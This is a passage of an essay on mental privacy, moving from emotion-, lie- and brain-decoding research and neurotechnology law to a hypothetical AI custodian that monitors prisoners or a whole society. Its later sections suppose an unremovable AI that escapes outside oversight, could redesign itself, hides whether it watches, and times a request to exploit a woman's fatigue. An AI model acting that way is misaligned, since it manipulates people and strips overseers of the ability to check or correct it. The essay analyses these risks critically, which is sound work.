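Research on faces gives little reason to believe LEO Technologies' claim that its prison cameras can recognise facial expressions that mean an attack is coming. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed studies of whether facial movements reveal emotions. Angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but by Barrett's estimate they do so less than 30 per cent of the time. Software that treated a scowl as the sign of anger would miss most angry people and flag people who were scowling because they were concentrating or had a stomach ache. The men at Wellingborough, who hid their fear behind a straight face, would have been even harder to read.

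A pulse is harder to control than a facial expression, but also harder to interpret. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (2018), a meta-analysis of about 200 studies, found no distinct pattern of heart rate, sweating and similar signals for each emotion. Voices are similarly hard to interpret.

Writing can reveal more. Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues compared the Facebook posts of 683 hospital patients with their medical records in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018). Given one patient who was later diagnosed with depression and one who was not, their program would pick the right one about 69 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell found in 2015 that a program using people's Facebook likes predicted their answers to a personality questionnaire slightly better than their friends did. Newer language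 models may do better than either program. But these programs estimate lasting conditions or traits, and knowing that a man is anxious and sociable doesn't tell someone what he is thinking this afternoon.

Lies are hard for both people and machines to detect. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of experiments with about 24,000 people and found that participants correctly told lies from truths 54 per cent of the time. The polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning, does better. But the US National Research Council calculated in 2003 that if a fairly accurate polygraph were used to screen 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and set to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Training better software requires recordings of people who are known to be lying, and researchers often have to use volunteers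 who lie on instruction and have little to lose.

The methods compare as follows:

| Source of information | What researchers have recovered | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI scanner | The gist of stories heard, and which of five stories someone was imagining | Lie still and pay attention, for an hour or more of training |
| Electrodes in the motor cortex | Set sentences said silently, with word error rates of 14 to 54 per cent, and traces of counting and memorising | Have brain surgery and take part in training |
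| MEG scanner | Sentences during typing, with a 39 per cent word error rate, and imagined words better than chance | Sit still and type, or imagine words on cue |
| EEG cap | Words during silent reading, better than chance | Wear the cap and read for many hours |
| Face and voice | Weak clues to emotion | Be in view or within earshot |
| Pulse and sweat | Agitation, but not its cause | Wear a sensor or, for the pulse, be in view of a suitable camera |
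| Writing and online habits | Rough odds of depression, and personality scores | Have written or clicked on something |

### A silent sentence and what someone thinks

Suppose a decoder improved until it could transcribe every word a person silently said. A prisoner thinks, "I'm going to kill him." He may be planning a murder, but he may also be remembering a film or fuming at a cellmate. Even a perfect transcript would not show which. A spoken threat can be just as ambiguous, but the speaker at least chose to say it. People silently try out many sentences that they then reject, which is part of what Westin meant by the autonomy that privacy protects.

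Much of what people think may never become a sentence. Kunz and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how much people use language to think, and that inner monologue probably varies from person to person. They suggest that decoding may work only for concrete uses of inner speech, such as counting or recalling the words of a song. A man's grudge against his brother may affect how he acts for years without his ever putting it into words. Someone who knew him well might infer it from his behaviour even if a decoder of inner speech missed it.

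A real decoder would also make mistakes, and the person would have trouble disproving them. Brain2Qwerty's second version uses a language model to turn noisy signals into fluent sentences. When one volunteer's target sentence was about cars not being allowed somewhere, the program returned "had she not fallen down the stairs". The researchers caught the error because they knew the target sentence. *Seeing Without Seeing* points out that a private thought has no outside record to check against. Its review of imagined pictures adds that a decoder might detect something a person would sincerely deny having imagined.

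People could try to avoid thoughts that might get them into trouble, but this is difficult. In a 1987 experiment, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes without thinking of a white bear. The students kept thinking of it. The volunteers in Texas had more success by thinking about animals or another story, but they only had to do it for a short time.

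### Laws on mental privacy

In November 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls on governments to protect freedom of thought and to make sure nobody uses the technology for social control or for "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance of mental states". It covers brain recordings, as well as data such as eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance when someone uses them to infer a mental state. The recommendation isn't legally binding, although Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* suggests it could become a starting point for binding laws. The word "unlawful" also leaves room for a government to pass a law that makes such surveillance legal.

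Some binding laws exist. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws, but these laws mainly regulate businesses, and California's doesn't cover anything inferred from non-neural information, such as a face. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would normally stop a prison from using such systems on its guards but not on its prisoners, although other rules in the Act apply to emotion recognition outside work and schools.

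Human rights law may offer stronger protection. Governments can justify interfering with private life, as the Netherlands did over van der Graaf's camera, but the right to hold a thought or belief is absolute. Lawyers disagree about whether a state would violate that right by reading a thought without punishing or changing it.

India's Supreme Court considered cruder techniques in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010). Police had been using polygraphs, "truth serum" drugs and a brain test meant to show whether a suspect recognised details of a crime. The judges ruled that nobody could be forced to undergo any of them, mainly because of the rights against self-incrimination and to personal liberty. It is less clear how such a ruling would help a prisoner whose keepers wanted to monitor his mind to prevent his suicide, the Dutch governor's main stated reason for the camera.

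## What an AI custodian could remove that prisons left in place

Laws on mental privacy help a prisoner only if someone can enforce them against his keepers. Judges and ombudsmen ruled against some of the prisons and hospitals described so far, though often after the surveillance had taken place. But inmates kept much to themselves without relying on the law, because their keepers were short of time, misunderstood what they saw, or preferred not to look.

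### Why some things stayed private

A watcher may miss something because attention, memory, understanding or money runs out. A rule may forbid looking, or whoever set up the system may have left out a room or a channel on purpose. Or a watcher who could look may choose not to, out of sympathy, laziness or self-interest. The cases compare as follows:

| Case | Unobserved because of the watcher's limits | Because of rules or design | Because of sympathy or neglect |
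|---|---|---|---|
| Mehinaku village | What people did in the woods | Men's talk in the men's house | Little, though villagers kept quiet in public about thefts they knew of |
| Panopticon, as planned | Each prisoner for about 99.5 per cent of the day | A little, behind the screen at the privy | Nothing, if the inspectors did their job |
| St. Elizabeths | Drinking in the woods, things in a stash | Time in the few private bedrooms | Poker under the tree |
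| Wellingborough | Feelings behind a mask, crying in a cell | Little | Lapses that teachers did not report |
| Filmed cells in Europe | Thoughts, motives, hands under a blanket | Sound in Abdeslam's cell, van der Graaf's days after his hunger strike | Little on record |
| Isolation units and Hanoi | Notes, voices in pipes, tapped messages | Some talks with lawyers | Little on record |
| Helsinki households | Thoughts, and most of what people did elsewhere | Anything the volunteers had not agreed to record | Nothing on record |
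| Phone factory | Faster methods, hidden when a manager came near | Work behind the curtain | Tricks that line leaders ignored |
| English psychiatric wards | The reason for a fast pulse | The bathroom, sound in the bedroom | Emergencies, when staff silenced an alarm |
| Automated prison monitoring | Quiet talk in a yard, calls on smuggled phones | Calls to lawyers, in principle | Offences that a guard lets pass |
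| Brain decoders | Nearly all free thought | Inner speech, when a password blocks it | Nothing on record |

Some of the things in the last column did people no good. A teacher who didn't report a tearful prisoner was being kind, but staff on an Essex ward silenced an alarm and left a 16-year-old girl without help.

### From a limit to a gift

Suppose an AI custodian far more capable than any existing system ran one of these places and tried to observe everything it could. There is a simple argument that the people living there would keep only the privacy it chose to give them:

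1. Whatever inmates kept private, they kept because of the watcher's limits, a rule, or the watcher's sympathy or neglect.
2. A capable enough custodian would no longer run short of attention, memory, understanding or money for watching.
3. A rule restrains a watcher only if someone else can enforce it, and nobody could enforce one against a custodian that people cannot remove.
4. Sympathy and neglect protected inmates because guards had motives of their own. A custodian that did all the watching itself would have no guards to feel sorry for anyone or fall asleep.
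5. Whatever stayed private would therefore do so because the custodian allowed it.

Shortages of attention, memory and money already limit surveillance less than they once did. Software monitors every bed on a ward at once, and American authorities search old calls that both speakers have forgotten. The argument is weakest on understanding, because decoders recover very little free thought. A custodian could make up for some of this by watching a man for years, or by requiring him to spend an hour in the scanner to get something he needed. Parts of his inner life might still escape it, perhaps including parts he couldn't describe himself.

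Complete monitoring would defeat even the one-time pad, a code that an unlimited computer can't break. Two people share a list of random numbers, shift each letter of a message by the next number on the list, and never use the list again. Every message of that length is then equally consistent with what an eavesdropper hears, but the custodian would have watched them write the list. Two old friends might do better by referring to something that happened before the monitoring began ("the same as at Anna's wedding"), as long as no record of the wedding existed.

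The step about rules also has an exception, because people might build a custodian that could not look into bathrooms, or divide the work among several systems that checked each other. Privacy would then depend on the designers' choices, and would last as long as the custodian did not redesign itself or the building. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review in the Yale Law Journal, contrasts privacy secured by rules and design, which it favors, with privacy that the disempowered have to "grab". Prisoners have mostly relied on grabbing privacy, and a custodian that could see them do it would leave them with only the rules.

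The political philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could interfere whenever he liked. On that view, people lose something as soon as their privacy becomes a gift from the custodian, however generous it is. Someone who thinks that only actual interference makes people unfree would say that they lose nothing until the custodian looks. Either way, people who depended on a custodian's tolerance would have even more reason to please it than the card players at St. Elizabeths had to please their attendants.

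### Bostrom, Caplan and later writers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known description of total monitoring by machine. Bostrom supposes that someone may invent a technology that lets almost anyone destroy a city. If one person in a million would use it whatever the penalty, governments would have to stop about 8,000 people worldwide before they acted.

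In the "high-tech panopticon" he imagines for this purpose, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the images and sound in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. To protect privacy, software blurs intimate parts of the body and can withhold faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both people and machines monitor the officers.

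Bostrom gives an illustrative price for total surveillance of $140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion for eight billion people. The American federal contract for Verus, a call-monitoring program, already costs about $141 per prisoner per year, though it covers only calls and messages.

He did not recommend building the system or settle whether the arguments favored it on balance. He said little about the drawbacks, though he noted that people might become guarded and conventional if they thought everything was being recorded. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends political liberty against his case for surveillance. His scheme would also leave people more than an AI custodian might, since they would keep their own homes and human officers would decide how to respond to an alert.

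In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considered how long a regime with such control might last. His own summary, Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, points out that the main totalitarian regimes of the past were short-lived. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China loosened its controls after Mao. Caplan thinks that a regime's survival depends on who takes over, and that potential successors lose faith in it when they see how people live elsewhere. He therefore worries about any technology that solves the problem of succession, and about a world government, which would leave no other countries for successors to see.

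In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan repeated his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower, on the grounds that most long-lasting totalitarianism wouldn't be perpetual. Both estimates are little more than guesses, and they disagree less than they seem to, because Caplan's doesn't require the regime to last for ever.

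An AI custodian would have no succession problem, because it need not grow old or hand power to a reformer. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years. 80,000 Hours quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who expects AI to allow detailed monitoring of everything in public places, online and off, and to make the regimes that use it more stable. Ord adds that encryption and the internet have also given rebels new tools.

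Most of these writers assume people are in charge of the machines, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* lists some futures in which an AI rules. In "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. The physicist Max Tegmark described that world more fully in *Life 3.0* (2017), where everyone has to wear a bracelet or an implant that monitors them and can sedate, punish or kill them. It's probably the closest thing in this literature to an AI custodian, but Tegmark is more interested in whether people there would have meaningful lives than in the surveillance.

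Little of this work deals with private life under an AI that houses and feeds people. It covers whether such a regime could arise, how long it could last and whether people would be content, but hardly touches on where anyone would go to cry or what two friends could still keep between themselves.

### Hidden from the custodian, hidden from everyone else

A person with no privacy from the custodian could still have plenty from other people. Zack, who cried in his cell at Wellingborough so that other prisoners wouldn't see him, would be better off in a custodian's single room with a sound-proof door. Women on the prison staff would no longer watch Gorlov use the toilet. If the custodian never passed on what it saw, both men might have more privacy from human beings than they had in prison.

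Something similar has happened outside prisons. Over the past two centuries, growing wealth gave many people separate bedrooms, and a girl with a question about contraception can now look it up without asking anyone in her village. But governments and companies have learned far more about what people do in their bedrooms and what they look up. Facebook, for example, could read its users' posts whether they were public or visible only to friends. According to The Point's *Social Filter*, the company made posts public by default in 2010, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said people had got comfortable with sharing more openly. It later went back to showing new users' posts only to their friends.

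Even a custodian that wanted to keep people's secrets from each other would need to take some care. If a man tells it that he is afraid of his neighbour, and it moves the neighbour to another building the next day, the neighbour can guess who complained even though the custodian told nobody. Declining to answer a question can also reveal a secret. If a wife asks whether her husband has been seeing someone, and the custodian normally says "no" but this time declines to answer, she can infer that he has. To avoid this, it would have to refuse every such question, even when the truth would reassure her.

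Privacy from other people also can't replace privacy from the custodian when people want to discuss the custodian itself. Men in isolation at Pelican Bay organised a hunger strike partly by calling from cell to cell. A custodian that heard everything might let people complain about it to each other, but they couldn't plan anything against it without its knowing, and the more cautious might not even complain.

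### Would people get used to it?

According to Khawaja's (2024) review of his book, the philosopher Firmin DeBrabander argues at length, though reluctantly, for giving up privacy and learning to live without it. People have learned to live with a good deal of surveillance, but the Helsinki volunteers and some of the men at Broadmoor did so partly by keeping sensitive activities out of its reach, and complete monitoring would make that impossible. The nearest comparison is the British domestic workers who lost their ways of opting out, and in 2025 they were still putting on an act for the cameras.

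Surveillance in East Germany lasted much longer. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* (2026), a personal essay, reports that people who lived under the Stasi, the East German secret police, still measure every word decades after it was disbanded. Some may, but we can't tell from its claim how many. The evidence about trust is firmer. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared counties on either side of old district borders where the Stasi had used more informers on one side. Years after reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less.

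The effects of surveillance can therefore outlast it. But the Stasi used colleagues, friends and sometimes spouses as informers, and it could ruin someone's career or put them in prison. People learned to distrust each other because anyone might be an informer. A custodian with its own sensors wouldn't need informers, so it might do much less damage to friendships, even if people became just as careful about what they said to it.

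A survey would be a poor way to find out whether people had got used to an AI custodian, because the custodian would be reading their answers. A better sign would be whether, after a few years, they wept, prayed and wrote bad poems as freely as people who weren't watched.

### A watcher that does not judge

Much of the discomfort of being watched comes from expecting contempt or punishment. The men in the cookery class at Wellingborough, for example, could relax in front of a teacher they trusted not to hold things against them. In the Boston Review, the legal scholar William Simon complains that liberals worried about surveillance have forgotten that "eyes on the street" can be reassuring, and that a preoccupation with privacy can be a "pursuit of loneliness". People might hardly mind being watched by a custodian that never despised or punished anyone.

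This reply may well be right about shame. But a custodian that felt no contempt for a man who cries would still have to assess him, because he might need help. The Dutch governor cited van der Graaf's watery eyes as a reason to keep filming, and could have done so without thinking any less of him.

People sometimes behave in front of an observer as if nobody were there. Guards in the American Midwest talked about their private lives in front of inmates, and employers have long done the same in front of servants. In both cases, the people who relaxed had power over the ones listening, whereas an AI custodian would have power over the inmates it observed.

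A custodian that never judges people can still use what it knows about them. Suppose it wants a woman to move to another building, for reasons it thinks are good. It has noticed that she agrees to things when she is tired and has just spoken to her son, so it asks her at ten in the evening, after his call. It hasn't criticised or threatened her, and she might have agreed anyway. But it chose the moment using knowledge she never decided to share, and she couldn't do the same to it.

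### Living under an all-seeing God

Many religious people believe that God sees everything they do and think, and plenty of them find it a comfort. Devout people as a group aren't miserable, which suggests that an all-seeing watcher isn't intolerable in itself.

Experiments have mostly tested whether belief in a watching god makes people behave better. In 2007 the psychologists Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan had 50 people unscramble sentences, and half of them saw sentences with words such as "divine" and "God". Each person then divided ten dollars with an anonymous stranger. Those who had seen the religious words gave away $4.22 on average, and the others gave $1.84. In a second experiment, words about secular authority, such as "police" and "jury", worked almost as well. But a larger attempt to repeat the result, with 455 people, found no effect. Stronger evidence comes from a study of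 591 people in eight communities, which Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues published in 2016. People who thought their god knew more about human conduct and punished more of it gave more money to distant strangers of the same religion.

Whether the belief is good for people seems to depend on what the god is like. In a 2014 study based on a survey of American adults, Nava Silton and colleagues reported that believers in a punitive God had more symptoms such as social anxiety and paranoia, while believers in a benevolent God had fewer. This gives some support to the idea that a kind watcher does less harm, though anxious people may be more inclined to imagine a punitive God.

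A jailer differs from God in ways that limit the comparison. Someone who sins usually sees no immediate punishment, and can argue about what any later misfortune meant. An AI custodian could withhold food the next day, and everyone would know why. Believers also usually think that God made them, loves them and has no use for anything he learns. They can stop believing in God, but neither disbelief nor defiance would stop an AI custodian from watching. In *The Words* (1964), the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre recalls that as a boy he burned a small rug while playing with matches, and suddenly felt God looking at him. He was so angry at the intrusion that he swore, and he says God never looked at him again.

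People who feel they are in God's company can still mind being watched by others. One patient at Broadmoor worried that staff might have seen him praying, though he was presumably content for God to be watching.

### A promise not to look

A custodian could offer everyone one unwatched room. This would answer most of the complaints so far, provided people could trust the offer.

To check that a room was private, a woman would have to know that it contained no sensor, that no sensor outside could pick up what happened in it, and that the custodian wasn't inferring what happened from the rest of her day. She could take the panels off the wall, but the custodian would have made the wall, the screwdriver and any microphone detector she used. In Abdeslam's case, the prison had to log each viewing of his recordings, and judges or inspectors outside the prison could in principle demand the log.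 A custodian that nobody can remove answers to no outside body unless people set one up while they still could.

She might test the promise as Bentham expected prisoners to test the inspector, by misbehaving and waiting. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the custodian is secretly watching, and each day she says something in the room that it would dislike. If a watching custodian had a one in ten chance of giving itself away each time, it would have a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty days without doing so. Twenty days without a reaction should therefore lower her suspicion from 50 per cent to about 11. But a custodian determined to keep its secret would never react, so she would learn nothing even from twenty years without a reaction.

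Cryptographers have developed a stronger promise, that the watcher can learn only one fact. In secure multiparty computation, a group of computers processes information that none of them can read. Suppose a wristband measures the woman's pulse as 70. It picks a random number below 1,000, say 412, and sends it to one computer. It sends 658 to another, because 412 and 658 add up to 1,070, which leaves 70 once the thousand is dropped. Either number alone is compatible with any pulse. The two computers can then exchange more scrambled messages to find out whether her pulse is dangerously low, without either learning what it is.

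This would let a custodian save her life while knowing very little about her. It is the most promising technical idea here, although such methods are still slow and expensive. But it works only if the two computers don't secretly share their numbers, and a custodian that ran both could add the numbers together. She would need a wristband and at least one computer that the custodian didn't control, but a custodian by definition controls her living conditions.

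Perhaps people would only need to believe that no person was watching. For some purposes that would clearly be enough. Volunteers felt less afraid of the animated interviewer when they believed it was a computer, even if a person was secretly operating it. A man who wrongly thought he was alone could cry as freely as one who was. The "Protector God" in the Future of Life Institute's list hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and those people would not have to get used to feeling watched.

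Believing that a room is private does not protect someone who is hiding something that matters to the custodian. If a woman saves bread for a neighbour in a room she wrongly thinks is private, the custodian can stop her whenever it chooses. A false belief in privacy is also fragile. After reunification, the East German dissident Vera Wollenberger learned from the Stasi's files that her own husband had informed on her. Until then she had presumably had the comfort of a private marriage, and the discovery spoiled the marriage's past as well as its future. With a custodian, a rumour might do the same, because nobody could disprove it even if the promise of privacy were true.

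### People who have known nothing else

People born under a custodian might mind it much less, since they would have no earlier privacy to miss. They might also be worse off in ways they couldn't name. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* argues that adolescents need to try out beliefs and identities and then drop them without leaving a record, and claims that every society that organised the passage to adulthood gave them somewhere to do this. The claim about every society is sweeping, and secluded Mehinaku adolescents had parents teaching them and a spirit watching. Nobody has raised children under complete monitoring, so both guesses are untested. Old friends in such a generation also couldn't hide their meaning by alluding to an unrecorded wedding, because every wedding would be on record.

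A custodian could also shape the people who would judge it. In *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan quotes his own warning that an advanced totalitarian state might breed loyal citizens and raise them in its own "orphanages", making hidden sceptics very rare. If such citizens said they were happy to be watched, this would mainly show that the breeding had worked.

The Helsinki volunteers could drop out, and most prisoners can expect to go home, or at least know that home exists. Under a custodian that governed everyone, there would be no release date and no other country to compare with. Once the last people who remembered having privacy had died, nobody would know from experience how life with it had been different.
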